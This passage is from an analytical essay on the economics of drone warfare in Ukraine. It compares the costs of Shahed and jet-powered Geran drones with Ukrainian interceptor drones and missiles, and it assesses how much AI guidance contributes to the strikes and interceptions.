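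The firing rule from the first section supports that choice. At the truck price used above, the expected loss from a Hornet with a one-in-three chance of hitting a single truck is about $12,800. A $5,000 interceptor drone that succeeds half the time reduces that loss by $6,400, so it is barely worth launching. A $100,000 guided missile is not worth firing unless the Hornet is one of many or the cargo is worth far more than the truck. Even so, Russia has used short-range missile systems against Hornets.

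Closing the road had a clearer effect. Ukrainian attacks fell sharply in the middle weeks of May, when Russia introduced its traffic restrictions, though part of the drop may be due to a ceasefire from 9 to 11 May. By the end of the month attacks were rising again, and in June Ukraine struck the bypass roads, the railways and the temporary bridges Russia had built as replacements.

One Russian blogger thought Russia would need more than six to 12 months to adapt. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment was less sure that Ukraine's lead would last. He said in The Star's *Ukraine's drone commander wants to cut Crimea off from Russia* (2026) that Russia's elite drone unit, Rubicon, was working hard to neutralise it. In September, Farrell found that the 422nd was still hitting Russian supplies in the south despite Russian efforts to adapt. Ukraine was testing launches from weather balloons,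 which could extend the Hornet's range to about 300 kilometres.

### Software on other long-range drones

A year earlier, in June 2025, Ukraine had relied on onboard software in a much riskier operation, smuggling drones close to Russian bomber bases in trucks and launching them at the aircraft. After losing their signal, some drones kept to a programmed route and struck their assigned targets automatically, according to 24 Kanal. The claim comes from Ukraine, and no published count separates hits made by software from hits made by pilots. Such a backup is worth far more than usual in this kind of raid because surprise works only once and there is no second wave to make up for lost drones. The Institute for the Study of War judged at the time that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale, according to a Business Insider story that the institute republished.

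Russia has reportedly gone further in letting machines pick targets. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* describes the V2U, an attack drone that Ukrainian forces intercepted near Pokrovsk in October 2025, as choosing its own targets. It dates the first confirmed combat use of a Shahed-type drone with a camera, an AI module and a radio link to 19 June 2025, and lists the newer Geran-4 as able to find and strike targets by itself. Wreckage can show that a drone carries the hardware for this, but not how often it chooses correctly or whether its crew had already restricted it to a particular area or type of target.

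Russia's results suggest that onboard software is a poor substitute for a good satellite link. SpaceX cut off Russian forces' Starlink access on 1 February 2026. The military analyst Kirill Mikhailov told The Insider that Russia's mid-range strikes then suffered because crews had to rely on machine vision that did not distinguish military from civilian targets. Ukraine's Hornets combine satellite control with onboard software and a human who chooses the target.

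### Was AI decisive?

David Axe, the journalist behind Trench Art, argues that AI guidance "may prove to be a decisive development" on mid-range drones. His best evidence is that the relentless attacks on convoys began in the spring of 2026, when drones with AI targeting became common. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, called middle strikes "currently decisive" in a Reuters report carried in Odisha Bytes' *From Front Lines To Refineries*, but he was referring to the strikes, many of which used other drones, and not to AI.

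An analyst at RUSI explains the weakening of Russian attacks differently. The analyst gives some credit to better use of drones, but much more to "a better integration of drones, infantry, artillery and other tools" (RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*). In the analyst's view, Ukraine was also fixing its own problems, and lower casualties were letting its brigades recover.

The timeline supports the RUSI analyst's account of how the change began. Russia's average advance fell from 9.8 square kilometres a day in the first four months of 2025 to 2.9 in the same months of 2026, according to the Institute for the Study of War. In the second half of February, Ukraine took back more land than it lost. ACLED recorded only 11 attacks on vehicles along the R-280 in March, so the campaign against trucks can't have started the slowdown, though it may have prolonged it. Ukraine had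 been destroying Russian air defences since late 2025, and Russia's reported casualties had exceeded its recruitment since December.

The Hornet was not new either, as Ukrainian units had flown it since spring 2025, a year before the campaign grew rapidly. Mikhailov notes that the FP-2 also existed for half a year before Ukraine used it on a mass scale, and he attributes the recent gains more to organisation than to technology. In *How Ukraine’s new drone tactics are causing chaos for the Russian army* (2026), Justin Bronk of RUSI also credits Ukraine's long-range strikes, which had forced Russia to spread out its air defences and left gaps for mid-range drones.

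Users of the drone give a similar account. An Omega deputy commander with the call sign Chicago told Okunev that his unit now makes as many successful strikes in a day as it used to make in a week. He gave the Hornet much of the credit, but also cited better tactics, more experienced crews, closer work with intelligence units and faster decisions.

Guidance alone cannot explain his sevenfold increase. If the unit's drones used to hit a third of the time, perfect guidance could only have tripled its hits, so the crews must also have launched more than twice as many drones. If they used to hit 20 percent of the time, perfect guidance could have multiplied hits by five, and launches must still have risen by 40 percent. Okunev's article suggests that better supply allowed the extra launches. Comparable Ukrainian drones arrived in single-digit quantities, while Hornets were cheap and plentiful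 enough for crews to launch one after another.

AI probably mattered for hitting moving trucks with cheap drones, whose control links can fail during the dive. Ukraine could have attacked depots, bridges and radars without it, using satellite-controlled drones with larger warheads. Even a very successful campaign against supplies doesn't retake territory by itself, and Kofman thinks pushing Russian forces back would still require a coordinated ground offensive.

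A unit could measure how much the automatic lock adds by recording its Hornet strikes with and without it. Most strikes used the lock and some did not, so Ukrainian units may already have the data, but nobody has published it.

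## Propeller-driven Shahed drones against Ukraine's air defences

Russia's standard Shahed-type drone is propeller-driven, with a range of about 2,000 kilometres and a warhead of 40 to 50 kilograms. Russia uses it mainly against Ukrainian cities and infrastructure. Ukraine's defences range from machine guns on trucks to Patriot missiles. Since 2025 they have also included large numbers of interceptor drones, which cost less than the drones they destroy.

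### What each hit costs Russia

Between 28 September 2022 and 28 December 2024, Russia launched more than 19,000 missiles and drones at Ukraine, including over 14,700 one-way attack drones. CSIS took these totals from Ukrainian air force posts compiled by Petro Ivaniuk. Fewer than 10 percent of the drones reached their targets, so CSIS put the cost at about $350,000 per target struck.

Russian missiles got through far more often than Shaheds but were also far more expensive. The Kh-22, an air-launched cruise missile, reached its target 94.6 percent of the time and was probably Russia's most cost-effective missile, at around $1 million per target struck. A Shahed costs less per target struck, but a Kh-22 costs less per kilogram of explosive delivered. The Kh-22 carries about 1,000 kilograms, so each kilogram delivered costs about $1,000, compared with $7,000 for a Shahed. The Shahed is therefore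 more cost-effective only against targets that a small warhead can destroy.

Shaheds also help missiles get through. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, raids of more than 400 drones are mostly part of combined attacks with missiles, and the drones are mainly meant to exhaust the air defences. In some of these raids only about 5 percent of the drones hit anything, but that hit rate doesn't measure how much they helped the missiles.

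The cost per hit has changed a great deal since the CSIS study. The institute's monthly figures show 90 hits from 2,629 launches (3.4 percent) in January 2025 and 989 hits from 5,298 launches (18.7 percent) in October. At $35,000 per launch, a hit cost Russia about $1 million in January, as much as a hit with a Kh-22, and $187,000 in October.

### What a Shahed costs

CSIS's $35,000 is a guess, set deliberately high so as not to exaggerate how cheap the drones were. The lowest estimate it found was $20,000 to $30,000, from an Israeli missile expert in January 2023. A British analyst who had examined parts of a captured drone estimated closer to $80,000, and *Forbes Ukraine* used $50,000. All three relied on observations from early in the war. By early 2024 Russia was building the drones itself, with African workers and Chinese components, and had begun to simplify them. Ukraine brought down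 one that October whose engine had no starter or flywheel. CSIS therefore thought the lowest estimates were realistic.

President Zelenskyy has given much higher prices. In an October 2025 Fox News interview, he put the cost of a Shahed at more than $100,000, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Zelenskyy reveals cost and efficiency rate of interceptor drones* (2025). Khomenko's report on the same interview for UNITED24 Media gives $120,000 to $150,000. Zelenskyy was asking for money to build interceptor drones, and a high Shahed price makes them look like a better investment.

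### Why CSIS did not calculate a ratio

To compare Ukraine's spending with Russia's, CSIS would have needed to know how often Ukraine used each of its weapons. Suppose Russia launches 100 drones for $3.5 million and Ukraine stops 90 of them. If machine guns and spoofing stop all 90 for an average of $1,000 each, the ratio of Ukraine's cost to Russia's is about 0.03 to 1. If $1 million missiles stop ten of the 90 instead, the ratio is 2.9 to 1. The two sides spend the same amount when missiles account for between three and four kills. CSIS's data was too coarse to show whether Ukraine was spending more or less than Russia.

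Decoys also distort cost-exchange estimates. In December 2025 Russia launched 5,131 drones, of which the Institute for Science and International Security counts 3,065 as strike drones. The 886 hits amount to 17 percent of all launches but 29 percent of the strike drones. If every drone cost $35,000, each hit cost Russia about $203,000, but if the decoys cost only $3,000 each, the figure falls to about $128,000. Counting decoys as Shaheds also overstates the value of the drones Ukraine's defences destroy, because every decoy shot down counts as a $35,000 loss.

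### Spoofing and machine guns

Spoofing can steer a Shahed off course because the drone navigates partly by satellite signals. The ground transmitter uses no ammunition, and diverting one more drone costs almost nothing. In its May 2025 brief, CSIS found that Ukraine was increasingly relying on electronic warfare because there were too many Shaheds to shoot down.

Russia responded with better antennas. A controlled reception pattern antenna combines the signals from several elements to suppress those from the direction of a jammer. The antennas on the latest Shaheds have 16 elements. The Institute for Science and International Security lists these antennas as one reason more drones got through in 2025, along with live cameras, radio modems and a focus on targets near the front or the border. It does not estimate how much each contributed.

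Machine guns are the other cheap defence. Ukraine's mobile fire groups drive to a drone's expected path and shoot at it as it passes. Euromaidan Press (2025) put their success rate at 35 to 40 percent, compared with 70 percent for interceptor drones in optimal conditions. For a long time most Shaheds flew at up to 1 kilometre, where the gunners could reach them, according to the 7th Air Assault Corps' *50% More Shahed Drones Shot Down in the Corps' Area of Responsibility* (2025). After Russia changed its tactics, the corps began using interceptor drones, which accounted for nine of the 16 Shaheds it shot down in September 2025.

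Ammunition may be the smallest part of a gun team's cost. If a team of four costs $400 a day in wages and shoots down one drone a week, each kill costs $2,800. At one drone a month, each kill costs about $12,000, so a team guarding a quiet area can cost more per kill than an interceptor drone.

### Missiles and the 85-to-1 ratio

A Patriot missile costs over $3 million, about 85 times as much as a $35,000 Shahed, as C4ISRNET calculated from CSIS's prices. The next table shows how this ratio of Ukraine's cost to Russia's changes with the price of a Shahed. The last column shows the same ratio for interceptor drones, using the $10,000 per interception that Zelenskyy cited in a March 2026 interview (Kyiv Post, *Ukraine Downs Drones for $10,000, US Uses $4M Missiles, Zelensky Says*).

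| Price of a Shahed | Where it comes from | $3 million Patriot missile | $10,000 interception by drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | Lowest estimate in the CSIS study | 150 to 1 | 0.50 to 1 |
| $35,000 | CSIS's own assumption | 86 to 1 | 0.29 to 1 |
| $50,000 | *Forbes Ukraine* | 60 to 1 | 0.20 to 1 |
| $80,000 | British analyst | 38 to 1 | 0.13 to 1 |
| $150,000 | Zelenskyy's highest figure | 20 to 1 | 0.07 to 1 |

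Uncertainty about Shahed prices changes the size of the cost gap but not which side it favours. The Patriot's price is also uncertain. *Inside Ukraine's Interceptor Drone Innovations Swatting Down Thousands Of Russian Shaheds* (Altman, 2026) puts it at more than $5 million, which would raise the ratio to at least 143 to 1 for a $35,000 drone.

Cheaper missiles narrow the gap but still cost much more than the drones they shoot down. At $35,000 per Shahed, the cost ratio is about 29 to 1 for the $1 million missile that the NASAMS system fires and 12 to 1 for the $430,000 missile of the German IRIS-T.

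The 85-to-1 figure is for a shot Ukraine tries to avoid. Andrii Hrytseniuk, who heads Brave1, the government's defence technology hub, told Altman that using Patriots against Shaheds "absolutely doesn't make any sense", and that interceptor drones would never replace Patriots against ballistic missiles. None of these sources reports how many Patriots Ukraine has fired at Shaheds. With a 90 percent chance of a kill, a $3 million missile is worth firing only if the drone would otherwise do more than about $3.3 million of damage on average.

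Scarcity gives Ukraine a stronger reason to conserve its Patriot missiles. Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower* reports that Ukraine used about 700 PAC-3 missiles in four months of the winter of 2025–26, while the manufacturer made about 600 in 2025. Ukraine was using them at about 3.5 times the manufacturer's 2025 production rate.

### How an interceptor drone catches a Shahed

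The Sting, a small quadcopter made by the Ukrainian company Wild Hornets, can fly at over 300 km/h and has a range of about 25 kilometres. Its rival, SkyFall's P1-Sun, reaches 310 km/h, has a range of 33 kilometres and carries up to 800 grams, according to Konyk (2026), *Ukrainian-made P1-SUN interceptors*.

An interception usually starts with a radar track or a report from acoustic sensors. A navigator directs the pilot towards the Shahed until it appears on the interceptor drone's camera. The pilot then rams the Shahed or detonates the explosive close by.

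Warning time largely determines whether a P1-Sun can catch a Shahed from behind. A propeller-driven Shahed flies at roughly 180 km/h, and a P1-Sun chasing it closes the gap at about 130 km/h. If the Shahed is 10 kilometres ahead at launch, the chase takes nearly five minutes and covers 24 kilometres. If the crew launches five minutes after the Shahed has passed overhead, the gap is 15 kilometres and the P1-Sun would have to fly 36 kilometres, which is beyond its range.

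Russia has tried to make Shaheds harder to chase. By January 2026, some had rear-facing infrared spotlights to blind the pursuing pilot's camera, and others carried air-to-air missiles, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, cited by C4ISRNET.

Published prices for interceptor drones range from $950, for the Chaika in 2025, to $5,000, the upper figure given by Zelenskyy. Just Security puts the Sting at about $2,500. The P1-Sun costs around $1,000 according to DroneXL (2026) and roughly $3,000 according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026*, though the two outlets may be describing different versions.

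One night in March 2026, a two-person crew shot down 23 Shaheds with Sting interceptors, then a record for Ukraine's armed forces. Even at four Stings per kill, the interceptors would have cost $230,000, against $805,000 for 23 Shaheds at $35,000 each. But the night was exceptional, and a fair estimate has to include crews that launched Stings and missed.

### Failed launches, crews and radars

Officials usually put the success rate of interceptor drones at 60 to 70 percent. Zelenskyy said 68 percent in October 2025, and in January 2026 Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council said more than 60 percent of missions succeeded. But Oleksandr Syrskyi, then the commander-in-chief, reported that interceptor drones flew about 6,300 sorties in February 2026 and destroyed more than 1,500 Russian drones. That is about one kill for every 4.2 sorties, or 24 percent.

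Both figures could be correct if a "mission" means everything a unit launches at one target. Four sorties that each succeed 24 percent of the time have a 67 percent chance of at least one kill. Zelenskyy also said that Ukraine might use two or three interceptors against one Shahed, which is consistent with this. If each interceptor succeeded 68 percent of the time, Ukraine would need an average of about 1.5 per Shahed.

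The next table starts with a $4,000 interceptor and adds the missing costs one at a time. The assumed crew of four costs $400 a day and flies one sortie a day on average. The last row covers a case in which a third of the drones destroyed are $3,000 decoys, since C4ISRNET reports that decoys made up roughly a third of Russia's mass attacks.

| What the calculation includes | Ukraine's cost per kill | Average value of the drone destroyed | Cost-exchange ratio |
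|---|---|---|---|
| One interceptor that never misses | $4,000 | $35,000 | 0.11 to 1 |
| Zelenskyy's cost per interception | $10,000 | $35,000 | 0.29 to 1 |
| 4.2 interceptors lost per kill | $16,800 | $35,000 | 0.48 to 1 |
| The same, plus crews | $18,500 | $35,000 | 0.53 to 1 |
| The same, with a third of kills being decoys | $18,500 | $24,300 | 0.76 to 1 |

Ukraine's cost-exchange ratio is about seven times worse under the full calculation than when only the interceptor's price is counted, but it is still more than 100 times better than the Patriot's.

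The last three rows probably overstate Ukraine's costs, because an interceptor that misses can sometimes fly home. P1-Sun crews learn to disarm the interceptor, land it and reuse it. If half of the unsuccessful interceptors in February returned, Ukraine lost 2.6 for each kill, at a cost of $10,400, which is close to Zelenskyy's figure of $10,000. With crews and decoys included, the ratio would then be 0.50 to 1.

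The table leaves out radars, ground stations and antennas, and these sources do not include Ukraine's spending on them. In the worst case, Ukraine could spend about $5,900 per kill on ground equipment before its total costs exceeded the value of the drones it destroys. At 1,500 kills a month, that is about $8.8 million a month. If half of the interceptors that miss return, it is about $18 million.

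Radars probably deserve a large share of that money. An officer with the call sign Phoenix, who commands drone operations for Lazar's Group, one of Ukraine's most effective interceptor units, told C4ISRNET, "We just need better radar." In December 2026, UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day* still described the country's radar coverage as far from complete. Ukraine's ground radars include Swedish Giraffes, which detect targets up to 100 kilometres away, and RADA systems, which track them at 10 to 35 kilometres. These radars also serve the guns and missiles, so charging their full cost to the interceptor drones would be unfair.

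The Ukrainian charity Come Back Alive publishes a ratio that includes some of the equipment. The Japan Times reported that by October 2025, drones and equipment from the charity had brought down more than 3,000 Russian drones worth $195 million, over a dozen times what it had spent. This implies that the charity spent at most about $5,400 per kill, for a ratio of 0.08 to 1. But it did not pay the crews or provide the national radar network, and it valued the Russian drones at an average of $65,000. At $35,000 each, the ratio would be 0.15 to 1.

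Training operators is another hidden cost. In *Interceptor Training and Employment*, Bower and Martire (2026) describe the P1-Sun course they attended as US soldiers. Most of the 30 to 40 students had just finished a three-week course on an ordinary FPV drone, yet nearly half the class failed the entry test. Those who passed trained for four days as both pilots and navigators, then took a written exam and a flight test, which some failed.

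Bower and Martire also found that only six to eight interceptors could fly in one area at once before their radio links began to interfere with each other. If each sortie takes 15 minutes, that allows 24 to 32 sorties an hour, which would destroy six to eight Shaheds at February's success rate, however many cheap interceptors were available. Crews can raise this limit by using other frequencies or spreading out, but both require more equipment.

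### The share of kills in 2026

Interceptor drones went from an experiment to the main defence in about a year. They had destroyed just over 100 Russian strike drones by March 2025. Ukraine made 100,000 interceptors in 2025, and by January 2026 its forces were receiving more than 1,500 a day, according to Euronews (2026).

In February interceptor drones accounted for a third of all aerial targets Ukraine destroyed, and for more than 70 percent of the Shaheds shot down around Kyiv. In May Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that their share of Shahed kills had doubled in four months, while deliveries had grown 2.6 times, according to Ukrinform's *Shahed drone interception rate doubled over past four months*. Hrytseniuk told Altman the same month that interceptors were destroying most Shaheds. If both men were right, the share was above half by May and above a quarter at the start of the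 year.

Totals for individual models come mostly from their makers. SkyFall told the news agency Ukrinform in June that the P1-Sun had shot down more than 3,500 Shaheds in six months. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) gives the same number for all Ukrainian interceptors "by May". As a total for the year, that is too low, because interceptors made 1,500 kills in February alone, and sorties rose by nearly 55 percent in March, which would mean about 2,300 more kills at the same success rate. The figure may cover only May.

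Petrov reports in *Ukrainian Defence Minister outlines UAV interception gains and capability shortfalls* that Ukraine's overall interception rate rose at the same time, from 83 to 91 percent by June 2026, which nearly halved the share of Shaheds getting through. Fedorov also credited reviews held after each large attack, which led Ukraine to move its air defence units and reorganise their command, so interceptor drones do not explain the whole increase.

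On 6 December 2026 Commander-in-Chief Mykhailo Drapatyi said that Ukraine was intercepting 95 to 100 percent of ordinary Shaheds, depending on the weather, and that they were "no longer a problem for us". *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026) reports a much lower rate for the jet models that Russia had been launching in large numbers since the summer.

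Drapatyi's own forces had published lower figures for ordinary Shaheds. The Armed Forces of Ukraine put the October rate at 89 percent in *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October*. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, gave 91 percent for all drones other than jets during one week in late November. Ukraine may have improved in early December, but Drapatyi's range more likely describes good nights. Ukraine reported stopping 97 percent of the drones in a May raid of more than 1,300.

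Russia's cost per hit depends on the share of its drones that get through, so a change of a few percentage points in that share matters a great deal. The table assumes that each drone costs $35,000 and that every drone Ukraine fails to stop hits its target.

| Interception rate | Source | Drones getting through per 100 | Russia's cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | Petrov, before the increase | 17 | $206,000 |
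| 89% | Armed Forces of Ukraine, October 2026 | 11 | $318,000 |
| 91% | Vivdych, late November 2026 | 9 | $389,000 |
| 95% | Fenbert, low end of Drapatyi's range | 5 | $700,000 |
| 97% | Altman, one raid in May 2026 | 3 | $1,170,000 |

If Ukraine could sustain a 97 percent interception rate, a hit with a propeller-driven Shahed would cost Russia more than a hit with a Kh-22 did in the CSIS study. At the official interception rates for October and November, a Shahed hit remained far cheaper.

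These rates cover the whole air defence system. The armed forces credited October's result to aircraft, missile units, mobile fire groups and electronic warfare as well as drone operators.

### How much of the interception is autonomous

Human pilots achieved almost all of this. Maria Varenikova reported in the New York Times in June 2026 (reposted by Low, 2026) that the interceptors Ukraine began to deploy widely in August 2025 had no AI. SkyFall told her that its interceptors had made "dozens" of AI-assisted strikes on Shaheds since November, among thousands of interceptions. If "dozens" means 24 to 99, and the total is the 3,500 kills the company claimed for roughly the same period, AI assisted in about 1 to 3 percent of them.

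Even in those cases, software handled only part of the interception. Varenikova watched a test of the P1-Sun Long, a version with AI, against a replica of a Shahed. The software spotted the replica long before the pilot could have and marked it with a green square. The pilot flew closer until the shape was clear, ordered the drone to follow it and let go of the controls. Once the drone was near enough, the pilot pressed a button to strike. Militarnyi's *P1-SUN Long* gives the detection range as up to 1 kilometre and reports that SkyFall trained the software on combat recordings, simulations and a device that imitates a Shahed's heat.

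MaXon, a Ukrainian start-up, has automated more of the process. In June 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced, in *Next-generation interceptors*, a system that automates 95 percent of the interception cycle. The New York Times identified the system as MaXon's. The percentage refers to the steps in a single interception, not the share of Ukraine's interceptions that are automatic. An operator chooses the target and gives the order to engage. The drone then flies to the Shahed, identifies it and attacks. DroneXL reports that the first confirmed combat interceptions took place on 8 June in Kharkiv region, and that each drone costs about $3,500.

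The table shows who does what. Its last column describes a fully automated P1-Sun, which SkyFall was still testing as a proof of concept in June.

| Task | Ordinary interceptor | P1-Sun Long | MaXon | Planned P1-Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorising the attack | Human | Human | Human | Human, by approving the launch |
| Flying to the area | Pilot | Pilot | Software | Software |
| Spotting the Shahed on camera | Pilot | Software | Software | Software |
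| Steering the final approach | Pilot | Software | Software | Software |
| Ordering the final strike | Pilot | Pilot | Operator, when ordering the engagement | Nobody, though the pilot monitors |

In May, however, Hrytseniuk told Altman that Ukraine mostly keeps a human "on the loop", meaning that the machine proceeds unless a person cancels the attack. But he was answering a question about how Ukraine uses AI, so he may have been describing only the interceptors that have it. His organisation also supports the companies that develop the software. Phoenix, whose unit flies interceptors, told C4ISRNET earlier in the year that his pilots mostly flew by hand, because AI features "are nice, but sometimes they just aren't working".

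SkyFall's count covers only its own drones and ends in June. None of these sources includes a similar count for the Sting or for Merops, an American interceptor that Ukraine also uses, or a later kill count for MaXon's system. The autonomous share may therefore have been considerably higher by December.

Ukraine appears able to afford the software under the break-even formula. If a $3,000 interceptor succeeds on 24 percent of its sorties, a component that raises the rate to 36 percent is worth up to $1,500. The software may help more by saving pilots' time. A pilot can now fly only one interception at a time, but SkyFall says its planned system would let one person manage ten or more. The company says it can make 50,000 interceptors a month and that training enough skilled pilots is harder than building the drones.

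In April, Bower and Martire called push-button interception "economically and operationally divorced from reality". They argued that it needs elaborate radars, expensive cameras and computers, and unreliable AI models that are easily disrupted by conditions such as weather. MaXon's first combat interceptions came two months later, with a $3,500 drone, which is within the usual price range for piloted ones. That price answers the objection about the cost of the cameras and computers, but it does not include a radar.

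## Jet-powered drones against cheap interceptors

Russia responded to cheap interceptor drones by building attack drones to outrun them. Its first attempt, the Geran-3, was a Shahed with a small Chinese turbojet in place of the piston engine. It cruised at 280 to 330 km/h, and the fastest Ukrainian interceptors known in May 2026 could reach 340 km/h, according to Militarnyi's *Interceptor Drones Already Shooting Down Jet-Powered Drones*. UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000* reports that Ukrainian interceptors could engage the Geran-3 and that Russia then stopped making it.

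### The Geran-4 and Geran-5

Russia's next model, the Geran-4, has a sturdier body and an engine with about twice the thrust. HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, said Russia introduced it in May 2026 to counter interceptor drones (Kyiv Post, *Ukraine Releases Data on Russia’s New ‘Geran-4’ Jet Drone*). The Geran-5, which Russia first used in January, looks more like a small cruise missile than a Shahed.

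| | Propeller-driven Shahed | Geran-4 | Geran-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 185 km/h | 500 km/h | 600 km/h |
| Maximum altitude | not compared here | 5,000 m | 6,000 m |
| Warhead | 40–50 kg | at least 50 kg | 90 kg |
| Range | about 2,000 km | 450–850 km | about 1,000 km |

Almost all of these figures come from HUR. *Jet-powered "Geran-4" proved to be more expensive and has a shorter range* (UNN) gives the Geran-4 a range of 450 kilometres, while *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month* (Aris, 2026) gives 850. By either figure, Russia gave up more than half of the Shahed's range to gain speed.

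Russia is still increasing the Geran-5's speed. In November HUR reported an upgraded version that can reach 1,000 km/h, according to NV's *Russian Geran-5 drone operates like miniature cruise missile* (2026). That is probably its peak speed, since Vivdych (2026), in *Russia’s Geran-5 has hit 1,000 km/h in maneuvers*, attributes the figure to manoeuvres, not cruising flight.

HUR estimated in August that Russia was making about 3,000 Geran-4s and Geran-5s a month. Launches rose just as quickly.

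| Period | Jet-powered drones launched |
|---|---|
| All of 2025 | about 180 |
| June 2026 | 300–350 |
| July 2026 | about 1,500 |
| 1–30 August 2026 | more than 2,500 |
| September 2026, to about the 26th | 2,730 |

The September figure works out at about 105 a day, or 3,150 a month, which is close to the production estimate. It also fits Ukrainian government adviser Serhii Beskrestnov's observation that Russia was launching the drones practically straight from the factory. Eric Schmidt mentioned a much higher estimate, of 80,000 jet drones by December, in remarks that the Ukrainian news site LB.ua examined in September. At 3,000 a month, Russia would need more than two years to build that many.

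### Why speed defeats a slow interceptor

Suppose a radar detects a drone 30 kilometres away, roughly where one flying at 50 metres comes over the horizon. The interceptor crew needs three minutes to identify the drone, get permission to attack and launch. A propeller-driven Shahed reaches the crew in 9.7 minutes, leaving 6.7 minutes after launch. A drone flying twice as fast arrives in 4.9 minutes, leaving 1.9. Doubling the speed halves the total time but removes almost three-quarters of the time left after launch, because the crew still needs three minutes. A Geran-4 at 500 km/h leaves 36 seconds, and a Geran-5 at 600 km/h is overhead as the interceptor takes off.

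A P1-Sun flying at 310 km/h can catch a propeller-driven Shahed from behind, but a Geran-4 at full speed flies 190 km/h faster than the interceptor. The P1-Sun can hit a Geran-4 at that speed only by starting ahead of it and meeting it from the front.

Starting ahead is not enough if the crew is too far to one side. Let R be the distance to the drone at launch and y the distance between the crew and the drone's flight path. Seen from the launch point, the drone moves sideways at its own speed multiplied by y/R, and the interceptor has to keep up with that movement. If the interceptor's speed is v and the drone's is V, an interception is possible only when

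y ≤ R × v/V.

With the drone 20 kilometres away, a crew with a 310 km/h interceptor must be within 12.4 kilometres of a Geran-4's path.

The next table shows how wide a strip of sky one crew can defend under this rule. It assumes detection at 30 kilometres, a drone flying straight, and an interceptor that reaches 310 km/h at once and can fly 33 kilometres.

| Drone's speed | Time to cover 30 km | Strip defended, 3-minute delay | Strip defended, 1-minute delay |
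|---|---|---|---|
| 185 km/h | 9.7 min | 56 km | 58 km |
| 370 km/h | 4.9 min | 26 km | 43 km |
| 500 km/h | 3.6 min | 8 km | 29 km |
| 600 km/h | 3.0 min | none | 22 km |
| 1,000 km/h | 1.8 min | none | 8 km |

Ukraine would need two crews to close a 100-kilometre gap against propeller-driven Shaheds and about 13 against Geran-4s. Cutting the delay to one minute would reduce the number needed against Geran-4s to four. Earlier warning would help at least as much. If radars further forward detect a Geran-4 at 100 kilometres, the crew has 12 minutes, more than it gets against a propeller-driven Shahed detected at 30 kilometres.

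Meeting a drone head-on also leaves very little time to aim. The P1-Sun Long's software can spot a Shahed from up to 1 kilometre away. The interceptor takes 29 seconds to close that distance when chasing a propeller-driven drone from behind, but only 4.4 seconds when meeting a Geran-4 head-on. If it misses the Geran-4, it can't turn round and try again.

### Interception rates since September

Ukraine's air force was stopping about 60 percent of Geran-4s and Geran-5s by mid-September, compared with 90 to 95 percent of other drones. Its spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, gave these figures to the Financial Times, according to h.ua's *Україна збиває лише близько 60% реактивних «Герань»* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the report. President Zelenskyy gave a slightly lower figure for September, about 55 percent of the 2,730 jet-powered drones launched.

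On 30 September Ukraine's air force reported shooting down or jamming 84 percent of Russia's jet-powered Shaheds, according to *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (NV, 2026). A single day's rate is a poor guide to the average. In late October the General Staff said Ukraine had intercepted an average of nearly 60 percent of Geran-4s over the previous three months, and 80 percent in some attacks, according to *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia’s Geran-4 jet drones, General Staff says* (Murdoch, 2026).

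A three-month average can hide an improvement. If Russia launched equal numbers in all three months and Ukraine stopped 55 percent in each of the first two, it must have stopped about 70 percent in the third. A later report of 77 percent for one week in late November suggests that the rate was rising.

On 6 December Commander-in-Chief Mykhailo Drapatyi said that Ukraine could stop "at least 80%" of jet-powered drones. Fenbert does not report the period or number of launches. At the same press conference, Drapatyi gave a higher rate for ordinary Shaheds than his own forces had published, so 80 percent may also describe good days. Even so, a rise from 55 to 80 percent would more than halve the share getting through, from 45 to 20 percent.

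### What speed costs Russia

Vladimir Putin said in September that Ukraine had no "antidote" to the new drones. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia’s new jet-powered drones* (2026) argues that Ukraine can build a defence but will struggle to pay for it, and that Russia has given up the older Gerans' main advantage, their low price. Estimates cited in the article suggest that the new drones cost several times as much to produce.

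HUR has priced only the Chinese engine, at $35,000 to $40,000, about what CSIS assumed for an entire propeller-driven Shahed. Adding the low end of that range to the price of a Shahed gives $70,000. The calculations below use $100,000, nearly three times the price of a Shahed. Ukrainska Pravda's *The jet threat* (2026) cites a leaked price of $1.4 million for the Shahed-238, Iran's jet model, but an Iranian sale price is a poor guide to what mass production costs Russia.

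The break-even formula applies to speed as it does to a guidance module, because Russia pays more for each drone and a larger share gets through. The last two columns show the most Russia could pay for speed without raising its cost per hit, depending on how many propeller-driven Shaheds Ukraine stops. They assume that a Shahed costs $35,000 and that every drone that gets through hits its target.

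| Jets stopped | Russia's cost per hit with a $100,000 jet | Speed is worth up to, if Ukraine stops 91% of ordinary Shaheds | Speed is worth up to, if it stops 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | $222,000 | $140,000 | $280,000 |
| 60% | $250,000 | $121,000 | $245,000 |
| 80% | $500,000 | $43,000 | $105,000 |

In September, jet-powered drones were a bargain for Russia at $100,000 each, because it was paying $65,000 for speed that was worth at least $140,000. If Ukraine now stops 80 percent of jets and 91 percent of ordinary Shaheds, speed is worth only slightly more than the cost of the engine alone, and ordinary Shaheds are cheaper per hit. But if Drapatyi is right that Ukraine stops at least 95 percent of ordinary Shaheds, the jets are still the better buy.

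A lower Shahed price, such as the one in Euromaidan Press' *Russia's Shaheds cost $10,000 each*, would weaken the case for jets. At that price and September's interception rate for jets, speed would justify paying up to $40,000 more per drone if Ukraine stopped 91 percent of ordinary Shaheds, and up to $80,000 more if it stopped 95 percent. But a Geran-5 carries about twice the explosive of a Shahed, so each hit can do more damage.

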